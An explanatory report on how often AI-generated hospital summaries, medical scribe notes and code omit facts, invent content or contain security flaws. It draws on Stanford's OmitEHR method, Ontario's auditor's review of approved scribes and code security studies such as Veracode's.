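The AI summaries matched the doctors' total score only because higher scores for conciseness offset lower scores for completeness. For a family doctor who needs to know what to do next, conciseness doesn't make up for missing information. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked the course of the illness, which is the main thing such a summary should describe, and nine lacked the management plan. Both raters distrusted nine AI summaries and none of the doctors'.

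The study may also have missed omissions, because the raters did not have the patients' records. They were unlikely to notice a missing scan unless the other summary mentioned it or the account made no sense without it. No rater identified a hallucination, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because raters without the records could not distinguish a plausible invention from a true statement.

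Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, found by contrast that AI summaries at New York University were at least as complete as the doctors' but contained more fabricated statements. Artificial time limits in the study may have influenced the comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with Epic.

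AI summaries did better still with cancer pathology reports, which describe tumour samples. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes a study in which researchers gave 94 lung cancer reports to six models that anyone can download. A panel of oncologists compared the results with summaries that physicians had already written. Summaries from four of the models, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, were rated more complete than the physicians' and similarly correct, according to the abstract by Liu, John and Sarkar. The largest differences were in genetic and molecular findings, which can determine a patient's treatment.

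This task is more like summarising the fee table than summarising years of notes. Each report lists test results, most of which belong in the summary. A doctor short of time may skip some genetic markers in a long list, whereas a model can work through all of them. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the Dutch one, but it does show that doctors' summaries are an imperfect standard for completeness. The Northwestern team was still developing an app and had not put it into clinical use.

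Singh and colleagues also reported fewer omissions in AI summaries than in doctors' summaries, across 401 admissions to the neonatal unit. The AI summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the doctors' 0.67. However, GPT-4o mini wrote the AI summaries and also graded both sets, using 72 items that clinicians had chosen. The developers had also revised the instructions 15 times to reduce omissions. Some of the difference could come from fitting the summaries to the grader, and a blinded review by doctors would help to show how much.

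### Errors and harm in use at Stanford

Stanford ran a ten-week pilot of another tool, MedAgentBrief, in a 24-bed hospital unit from August 2025. Every morning, 11 physicians received draft discharge summaries for their patients, which they could edit or ignore. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that, in feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the unedited drafts and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. The university also reports that 21 had potential for mild harm, but the other two figures leave only 11 drafts for that category.

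The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it omitted that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete. The oral antibiotics were preventive and were given because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

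These physicians were treating the patients, so they were better able than the Dutch raters to notice a missing fact. But the tool wrote drafts every day for ten weeks, and the 100 rated drafts were a small share of the total. A physician who first met the patient shortly before discharge would also have known less about the stay. The ratings are good evidence that serious harm was uncommon in this unit, but they cannot rule out rare, dangerous omissions. Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026, before introducing a similar one from the supplier of its patient record system.

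ChatEHR had many more users, but Stanford checked its summaries for unsupported claims, not omissions. The method breaks a summary into separate claims and searches the patient's record for support. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one such claim or none. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done what, or the purpose of a set of tests.

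This measures only precision, and shortening a summary would tend to reduce the number of unsupported claims even if the cuts removed something important. If the sample is typical, users received about 7,000 summaries in 12 weeks, containing about 16,500 unsupported claims in total. No comparable estimate exists for the facts those summaries left out.

### How OmitEHR finds omissions

*OmitEHR*, also from Stanford, is an attempt to measure omissions without a doctor reading every record. It covers the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. A computer can compare this text with the notes, but it also has to decide which of the hundreds of sentences in the notes belong in the summary. OmitEHR learns this from what doctors included in the past.

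The researchers collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, together with the hospital courses that doctors had written. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's text and gave it one of three labels:

- 0 if the doctor's text did not reflect it (63.5% of sentences)
- 1 if it was indirectly related, for example because it added a date or value to something in the text (30.5%)
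- 2 if the text stated the same fact (5.9%)

They then trained a smaller model to predict whether a sentence would get a label above 0. It uses the sentence's wording and position, the type of note, how often the sentence recurs and the other sentences from the stay. For a new patient, its prediction for a sentence $s$ is the salience score

$$f_{\text{sal}}(s \mid S) = P(\text{label} > 0 \mid S),$$

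where $S$ is the set of all sentences in the notes. A score of 0.9 means that the model gives a 90% probability that a doctor would have included the content of the sentence.

Coverage depends on the particular AI summary, $\hat{B}$. A language model gives each sentence a coverage label, $f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B})$, on the same scale from 0 to 2. OmitEHR does this only for the $K$ sentences with the highest salience and reports those that the summary does not cover:

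$$O(\hat{B}) = \text{Top}_K(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \} .$$

The intersection contains only sentences that rank high and are missing from the summary. An omitted sentence about a new diagnosis should qualify, while one about a routine normal finding should rank too low.

With $K = 100$, the check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Asking a language model to judge the salience of every sentence cost about six times as much. But an average stay had about 580 sentences, so OmitEHR did not check coverage for about 480 of them. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences labelled 1 or 2. Many stays had more than 100 such sentences, so no ranking could have included them all. When the researchers trained a version to find only directly stated facts, the top 100 contained 78.5% of those.

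### The omissions that clinicians confirmed

The researchers tested OmitEHR on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, they built a second system that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience but kept the same coverage check. Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten highest-ranked candidates for every summary and decided which were clinically meaningful omissions.

| Result | OmitEHR | Language model judging salience |
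|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Since the systems differed only in how they judged importance, learning from doctors' past summaries seems to have produced a better list. The advantage appeared further down the list, not in the top candidates, where at least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's and 52% of the other system's.

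The separate test of the ranking is less convincing. OmitEHR predicted GPT-5-mini's labels slightly better than GPT-5-mini itself did when it judged salience without seeing the doctor's summary. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled, GPT-5-mini did better, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.820 for OmitEHR, though the difference could be due to chance. The confirmed omissions are better evidence because they come from clinicians' judgements of finished summaries.

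The total number of omissions in a summary could be higher or lower than 5.64. The clinicians saw at most ten candidates from each system, and other omissions could have ranked lower or fallen outside the top 100. OmitEHR removed only identical sentences, so the same missing fact could be counted twice if two sentences worded it differently. The researchers also showed the clinicians a short AI-written explanation of each candidate, which may have made some look more important. They included no deliberately unimportant candidates, so it is unknown how often the clinicians would have accepted those.

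### Disagreement about what matters

The number of confirmed omissions falls by half, from 5.64 to 2.84, if both clinicians have to agree. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

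The clinicians gave the same verdict on 72% of OmitEHR's candidates. One accepted 117 of the 250 and the other 95, so they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.43. They agreed on 73.6% of the other system's candidates, but kappa was only 0.18 because both rejected most of them, which made chance agreement more likely.

Two clinicians agreed much more when labelling whether a doctor's summary reflected a given sentence (kappa 0.647) than when labelling omissions. The first task is mostly a comparison of two texts, so the higher kappa does not show that clinicians agree on which facts a summary needs.

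A larger group of clinicians in Belgium also disagreed often. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 of them to assess 30 summaries of realistic but altered discharge letters. The median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.36. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication section had the lowest scores and the weakest agreement. A hospital that relies on one doctor to grade its summaries could therefore get a very different omission rate than if it had used another doctor.

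### Learning doctors' omissions

Training on thousands of past summaries averages out some of these individual differences, but it can't correct a habit that most doctors share. OmitEHR learns what doctors included, which is not always what they should have included. The Northwestern results suggest that the gap between the two can be large, at least for genetic findings.

Suppose a scan for pneumonia also shows a small lump in the lung that needs another scan in six months. If doctors had mentioned such findings in only one summary in five, OmitEHR would learn to rank them low. A hundred other sentences could easily rank higher, and in that case the system would not check whether the AI summary mentioned the lump. The patient might then miss the second scan, as earlier patients might have when doctors left such findings out of their summaries.

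The test on 25 summaries could not reveal this problem, because the clinicians judged only sentences that one of the two systems had already selected. To find important sentences that both systems missed, the clinicians would have had to read the complete notes, which the researchers could not afford. A hospital could start with a cheaper test that checks every summary for a few kinds of fact that doctors are known to forget, such as unexpected scan findings and test results still pending at discharge, whatever their salience score.

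## AI note-takers approved for doctors in Ontario

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note about it for the patient's record. Hospital chart summaries draw on notes like these, so a fact that a scribe leaves out may be missing from every later summary. In Ontario, a public agency tested scribes on two simulated visits before it approved 20 products for doctors to buy. The province's auditor reported in May 2026 that the evaluators had found errors in the notes from all 20.

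### From the conversation to the note

*I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (Gordon, 2026) describes how an AI scribe works in a family practice. With the patient's permission, the doctor starts an app and leaves the phone on the desk. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and identifies who was speaking. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a medical note in a standard format, covering what the patient reported, what the examination showed and what the doctor decided. The doctor can correct this draft before adding it to the record.

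Topaz, quoted in The Hospitalist, points out that AI scribes can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, the scribe can't document it.

The transcript may also be wrong. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports two errors that geriatrician Nihal Haque found in patient notes. One note gave a patient's country as Iraq instead of Iran. Another recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker. Haque blames transcription for both, but the second error could have arisen when the model wrote the note, because "two drinks a week" is hard to mishear as not drinking.

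An AI scribe can write a wrong note from a correct transcript. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study in which Sebastian Fox, Luke Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one simulated visit, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

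Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the official page for the approved products, lists a requirement that they warn the user if they fail to process or transcribe part of a conversation. This should help with lost audio, but it would not help if the model received the whole transcript and left something out of the note.

### The test on two simulated visits

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, opened its list of approved AI scribes in April 2025. Doctors can also buy products that aren't on the list. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The bidders ran these through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which had advised on the process, then judged whether the notes were accurate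 and complete.

| Problem in the notes | Products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit | 17 |
| Missed such details in both visits | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |

The invented content included therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes contained the phrase "no masses found" or recorded that the patient had anxiety, although neither subject had come up. The statement about masses is particularly dangerous because another doctor could assume that someone had already checked for lumps.

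The auditor's overview chart makes omission look like the least common problem because it counts only the six products that missed mental-health details in both visits. The counts for the other two problems appear to include products that made the error only once. Counted that way, 17 products missed mental-health details, making omission the most common problem.

### Why the number of vendors matters

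If one product had missed the patient's mental-health problems, the cause could have been chance or a fault in that product. It is much harder to explain 17 misses out of 20 in this way. Suppose that each product had an even chance of missing a key detail in at least one of the two visits, and that the products failed independently. The probability of 17 or more misses would be

$$\sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.13\% ,$$

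or about 1 in 780. The true chance of a miss on these recordings was therefore probably well above half.

The products may not have failed independently, though. Several vendors could have built their scribes on the same company's language model, and even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, the 20 results contain less evidence than 20 separate tests would. This makes the calculation less exact, but a doctor still could not have avoided the problem by switching to another vendor.

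The counts are also no evidence that a few products were reliably better than the rest. Six products missed details in both visits, 11 in one and three in neither, so 23 of the 40 notes missed details. If every note had the same 57.5% chance of doing so, the expected numbers of products would be about 6.6, 9.8 and 3.6, close to the actual counts.

Another explanation fits about as well. The auditor does not give separate results for the two recordings, so all 11 products that missed details only once could have done so on the same one. Then 17 products would have failed on that recording and six on the other, perhaps because of something particular to that conversation, such as a patient who mentioned low mood only in passing.

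Two conversations are also too few to estimate how often scribes omit mental-health details in practice. Unless the evaluators also counted the physical symptoms missing from the notes, the two conversations cannot show that scribes omit mental-health details more often than others. To compare the two, testers would need many visits in which patients mention physical and mental problems equally clearly and at similar length.

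The vendors' AI scribes could have been less accurate than the notes they submitted. Vendors generated the notes without the evaluators watching, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe produced a good note one time in three, five attempts would yield at least one good note 87% of the time. Vendors had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the statement would still be true if they had picked the best of several unedited notes. The auditor found no evidence that any vendor did this and recommended live demonstrations in future.

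### How products with poor notes could pass

Supply Ontario scored the bidders out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. The table groups the auditor's figures under seven headings.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
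| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder with no points for accuracy could lose another 139 points elsewhere and still reach the pass mark of 371 out of 530. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12 points. But a bidder with no points for its presence in Ontario, which was worth 159, would have needed full marks for everything else to pass.

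Two invented bidders show what this could do to the ranking. Both get the average approved vendor's points on the other five criteria.

| | Poor notes, strong local presence | Perfect notes, weaker local presence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the notes | 0 | 20 |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 80 |
| Other criteria | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 416 | 357 |
| Result | Approved | Rejected |

The real vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, which was better than the first bidder. But under this scoring, the agency could not reject a product because of its notes alone.

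Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough. But the mandatory stage could not be relied on to remove products that wrote poor notes, because vendors passed it by declaring that their scribes met the requirements, including one to generate comprehensive notes. The two recordings were the agency's chance to check those declarations, and they counted for 20 points.

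The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, which is probably the more useful change. Even if accuracy earned three times as many points, a vendor could make up for bad notes with a strong local presence unless it also had to meet a minimum score.

Doctors had little reason to suspect any of this when the list opened. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) told them the approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions". OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, stressed in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) that primary care physicians had helped develop every criterion, including documentation accuracy. Neither statement gave the weight of the accuracy criterion.

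Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the agency's reliance on unverified information from vendors matters more than the hallucinations. They also cite Vescera's (2026) investigation, *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, which found that one approved scribe's website carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

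### The age of the test and other studies

Several critics objected that the results were old. Henry Li, an emergency doctor in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), dismissed errors by "2024-era scribes" as outdated, though he said scribes probably still hallucinate.

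They are right that the counts should not be used as current error rates. The list opened in April 2025, so the tests were more than a year old when the audit appeared, and vendors can change the underlying model at any time. But the objection does not excuse the scoring, because the agency had the evaluators' comments when it approved the products. Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond these 20 scribes and two recordings.

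In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two popular commercial scribes at MedStar Health, a US health system. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 notes. The residents checked the notes for errors, which two reviewers then sorted into four types.

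| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong statement | 4 | 6 |
| Inappropriate addition | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

Of the 44 notes, 31 (70%) had at least one error. Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's, or 69% overall. One note described an ear examination without recording which ear the finding concerned. The two products made similar numbers of errors, but the types of error differed significantly, so a hospital comparing only the totals would have missed the main difference between them.

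These figures could be higher in ordinary use, because a senior doctor had edited the scripts for clarity, whereas real patients interrupt, mumble and change the subject. The study is also no newer than the Ontario tests, so it can't be used to answer Li's objection.

A US Veterans Health Administration study published in April 2026 had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the quality of each note without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written it. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, by as much as 23 points out of 50, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

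Some of these recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians heard the same recordings, so difficult audio alone does not explain why the scribes did worse. The comparison may still overstate how good clinicians' notes are in practice, because a doctor at the end of a long day writes notes from memory.

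*Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a comparison of two scribes with doctors' usual methods in real outpatient visits. Doctors who used the scribes improved on some measures of burnout, but both products made clinically significant errors.

In at least one design, wrong entries were more common than omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. Of its 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, 36 were wrong entries, such as the wrong strength of tablet. The camera could pick up details that nobody read aloud. The task also had set fields, such as the drug's name and dose, so an empty field would have been easier to notice than a missing sentence in a free-form note.

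### The doctor's review as a safeguard

CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, Ontario's minister for public procurement, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors came from product testing, not real appointments. The errors did come from testing, but the agency then approved the same vendors, and the auditor, Shelley Spence, describes no requirement that they fix the errors first. In a Canadian Press report carried by CJME, Crawford said that practitioners would always review the notes. Spence replied that AI scribes were already in use and that she had asked her own doctor to check the transcript of her visit.

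Physicians similarly objected that the audit ignored their duty to check every note, although the Auditor General of Ontario mentions OntarioMD's guidelines on reviewing notes. The audit's criticism was that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes.

A doctor who took part in the visit is better placed to find mistakes than someone reading a summary of years of records. Haque spotted the errors about Iran and alcohol because the wrong words were on the screen. Omissions are harder to notice, as in other summaries, and Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may find it especially difficult to recall the missing details if they review their notes only after seeing several more patients. Haque told Glauser that he had not noticed any errors in how his scribe summarised visits. The scribe may summarise well, but he would have the same impression if it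 left out things he had forgotten.

Review could therefore change the mix of errors as well as their number. The MedStar notes contained 88 omissions and 39 other errors. If doctors caught half of the omissions and 90% of the other errors, 44 omissions and about four other errors would remain. Both rates are invented, but they follow the expected pattern that omissions are harder to catch. Omissions would then make up 92% of the errors in the finished records, up from 69% in the drafts.

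Careful review also takes some of the time that scribes are supposed to save. Crawford put the saving at about five hours a week, but Glauser cites a US study of five academic medical centres that found a saving of 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. A doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours would use up that saving by spending another 48 seconds on each note. TechTarget reports a concern that employers who expect greater efficiency may give clinicians more work and less protected time for checking.

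A compulsory confirmation would make doctors' responsibility explicit and might stop some of them from filing notes unread. It would not help them remember a missing detail, and after a few hundred notes they could start clicking without checking the note. A more specific prompt, such as one asking whether the patient had mentioned problems with mood or sleep, would at least direct their attention to details the Ontario scribes often missed.

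Some doctors try to prevent errors during the visit instead. Li often repeats key details back to patients, and others spell out drug names or give both the brand and generic names. If mishearing caused the wrong drugs in the Ontario notes, these habits should reduce such mistakes. They help less when a patient mentions a worry once and the doctor doesn't pick up on it.

Officials also point out that they knew of no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is some reassurance about obvious disasters, but people are unlikely to report an omission. If a note leaves out a patient's depression and the next doctor doesn't ask about it, the patient and doctor may never connect the missed question to the note. Omissions are also difficult to check for later because, as Gordon explains, most services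 delete the recording after a set period.

### Developments since the audit

Use of scribes keeps growing across Canada. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a national programme that offered free one-year licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians and had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits by June 2026. Unlike Ontario, its organisers included live demonstrations in their vendor tests. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of the clinicians called the tool valuable to their practice. Those ratings are good evidence that clinicians like using scribes, but they did not measure omissions in the notes.

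Opposition has continued. On 4 December, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argued in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that review by clinicians does not guarantee accuracy.

Supply Ontario reopened its list to new vendors in January 2026, before the audit came out. Vendors already on the list could not apply (Supply Ontario, 2026), so that round did not retest them. In reply to the audit, the agency said it would consider live demonstrations and examine whether future contracts could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed the notes. For existing contracts, it committed to annual security reports, which do not cover the quality of the notes.

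The auditor's office normally checks progress on its recommendations after two years and again after five. It did not recommend retesting the 20 approved products, although a test of the same size would need only 40 notes and would largely settle how much the products have improved. The test should use new recordings, because the vendors have had the old ones since they bid.

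## Code written from prompts that do not mention security

Anyone can run a generated program to see whether it works, but a doctor can't test a scribe's note that way. An insecure program can still pass this test, as the login page that stores passwords in readable form does.

### A query that works and leaks data

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a set of short programming tasks that the company, which sells tools for finding security flaws, gives to language models. In one of them, the model has to complete a Python function that takes a user's ID and fetches that user's record from a database. Either of these lines would do the job:

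```python
# Query built by joining strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Parameterised query
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

If the user types 42, both lines fetch record 42. But suppose the user types `' OR '1'='1` instead. In the first version, the opening quotation mark ends the ID early, and the database receives this query:

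```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the function returns everyone's records. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The parameterised version sends the query and the ID separately, so the database treats whatever the user typed as an ID and finds no match.

A functional test checks that software does what the user asked for. Both versions pass a functional test that looks up ID 42. A security test checks that software withstands a given misuse, and the first version would fail one that used the second input.

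### Weakness types and code scanners

SQL injection is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous types, and researchers often build their tests from that list.

To check thousands of generated programs, researchers mostly use static analysis, which searches source code for known weaknesses without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the common tools. Semgrep compares code with written patterns, such as text joined inside a database call. CodeQL can also follow data between functions to see whether the joined text could have come from a user.

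### Copilot in 2021

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete either securely or insecurely. They checked the 1,689 results with the analysis tool CodeQL or by hand, looking only for the weakness that each task was about, and found it in about 40% of them.

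The share of vulnerable programs depended heavily on the task. When the program had to list the contents of a folder that the user named, all 21 versions let an attacker run other commands. When it had to redirect web requests only if they were for one particular site, none of the 18 versions had the flaw. Across three SQL injection tasks, 33 of 57 programs (58%) were vulnerable.

### Naive prompts

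Copilot completed code that a programmer had already begun. By 2025 many people were describing what they wanted in ordinary language and letting the model write the code. *Can AI “Vibe Coding” Be Trusted?* (Bismut, 2025) reports that the company Backslash Security tested seven models with prompts it called "naive", such as "Add a comment section for feedback". The prompts covered ten types of weakness and did not mention security.

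Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, writing secure code for six of the ten vulnerability types, while three OpenAI models did so for only one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* points out that every model was vulnerable to at least four types. But none was vulnerable to SQL injection. Bismut does not report how many prompts Backslash used for each type or how it checked the code, so the exact scores are weak evidence. The contrast between SQL injection and the other types is more convincing because it also appears in a larger test.

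### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode's tasks cover four weaknesses in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. Each task is a single function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code. The model can fill the gap securely or insecurely, and the instructions do not mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the result.

According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average security pass rate was 56% in July 2026, across more than 100 models tested since the programme began. The average was 55% a year earlier. Of the 11 models in the latest round, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. Almost all of the code was free of syntax errors, but this does not show that it worked. Veracode checked a small sample by hand but did not run functional tests.

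The average conceals a sharp split between weaknesses, which Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) breaks down as follows.

| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | Use an algorithm that is still safe | 86% |
| SQL injection | Keep the user's text separate from the query | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | Stop a user's text from running as a script in other people's browsers | 15% |
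| Log injection | Stop a user's text from creating false entries in the program's log | 13% |

The summer figures in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) are all within a percentage point of these.

A model that always passed on cryptography and SQL injection and always failed on the other two weaknesses would score 50%, close to the score of most recent models. The overall rate therefore depends largely on which weaknesses Veracode chose. The average would have been about 84% if the test had covered only cryptography and SQL injection, and 14% if it had covered only the other two. The four rates in the table average 49%, but Veracode reported 55% for the spring. The company does not explain the difference, which could come from averaging over different sets of models.

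A software team could use the breakdown to prioritize its reviews, starting with all code that puts a user's text into a web page or a log.

### Why some flaws persist

Veracode blames old training code for part of the problem. Models learn from public programs, many of them insecure, and may reproduce the most common patterns. This could explain why only 29% of the Java code passed in the spring, compared with 57% to 62% for the other languages. Programmers were writing server software in Java before they recognised SQL injection as a weakness.

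But models pass 82% of the SQL injection tasks. If they simply copied the most common pattern, they should do badly on these tasks in every language, because Veracode also believes that older code contains more joined-string queries than parameterised ones. Copilot failed 58% of the time in 2021, which suggests that models have improved on this weakness, although its tasks were different. Newer training code could be the reason, or, as Backslash suspects, AI companies may have trained their models specifically to avoid such a well-known flaw.

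Data flow explains the split better. A parameterised query is the right choice wherever the ID came from, and a safe encryption algorithm is always better than a broken one. Preventing cross-site scripting is harder because the programmer has to know which text could have come from a user and whether another function has already escaped it. Escaping text twice can make a company's name appear on the page as `Smith &amp; Sons`.

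Veracode concluded in its spring update that models fail to track data across many lines or files, but its tasks can't show this because each contains only one function. Veracode wrote in 2025 that the models "have no way of determining" which variables need cleaning. A human programmer who saw only that function would often have to guess too. Veracode could test its explanation by giving models the same tasks with the rest of the program included. If the pass rate stayed near 15%, poor tracking of data would be a likely cause, but a large rise would suggest that the missing context was the problem.

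Veracode also suggests that AI companies reward models for working code during training, and insecure code usually works. That may be why syntax has improved so much faster than security. It does not explain why results differ between weaknesses, since a database query built by joining strings works just as well as an unsafe web page.

Some models do better than this pattern would suggest. In October 2025 the reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which work through a problem before answering, passed 70% and 72% of the tasks. OpenAI's non-reasoning version, GPT-5-chat, passed 52%. If all of GPT-5's code compiled, it passed 56 of the 80 tasks. At most 40 of those could have been about SQL injection or cryptography, so at least 16 were among the 40 tasks on the two difficult weaknesses. That is a pass rate of at least 40%, against an average of about 14%, so the model could evidently write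 secure answers to some of these tasks without seeing the rest of the program.

Veracode compares reasoning to an internal code review, and *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) offers some support for this. Blain and Noiseux gave five models 89 flawed programs that the same models had written, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. However, the paper reports no matching test with secure programs, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Reasoning does not guarantee secure code either. In Veracode's summer results, reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on security exercises, in which case reasoning would be only part of the cause.

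The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) describes the fall in the top score from 72% to 68% as a step backwards. On 80 tasks, the difference is about three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

### Asking for secure code

Three studies tested whether asking models for secure code makes their code more secure, and got very different results. The last of them, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), reports tests done for the security consultancy IOActive.

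| Study | Added instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bismut | "make sure you are writing secure code" | Scores rose from 10–60% to 20–100% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Follow security best practices and guard against numbers that grow too large | Share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8% |
| Flood | Several levels of security guidance | Scores rose by 5.4–6.8 points for Anthropic's models and 0.2–1.2 for OpenAI's, but fell for four of five locally run models |

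The type of weakness probably explains some of the disagreement. Many of Blain and Noiseux's tasks involved allocating memory in C, and the instruction made almost no difference on those tasks. Backslash tested JavaScript, in which programmers do not manage memory themselves. The model also matters, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 100% with Backslash's short request and GPT-4o reached 20%.

Backslash also sells detailed security rules, and all seven models scored 100% when given them. The company wrote the rules for specific weaknesses and languages, so this result does not show how well the rules work on flaws they do not cover.

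In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University automated the search for better instructions. They first had a model write harmless-looking Python tasks based on the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They kept the tasks for which the tested model produced code that Semgrep flagged, and set aside 250 for the final test. Even when told to write secure code, leading models wrote flawed code on these 250 tasks 23% of the time on average. In 12.7% of cases, the code was flawed but passed its functional tests, so a programmer relying on those tests would have accepted it.

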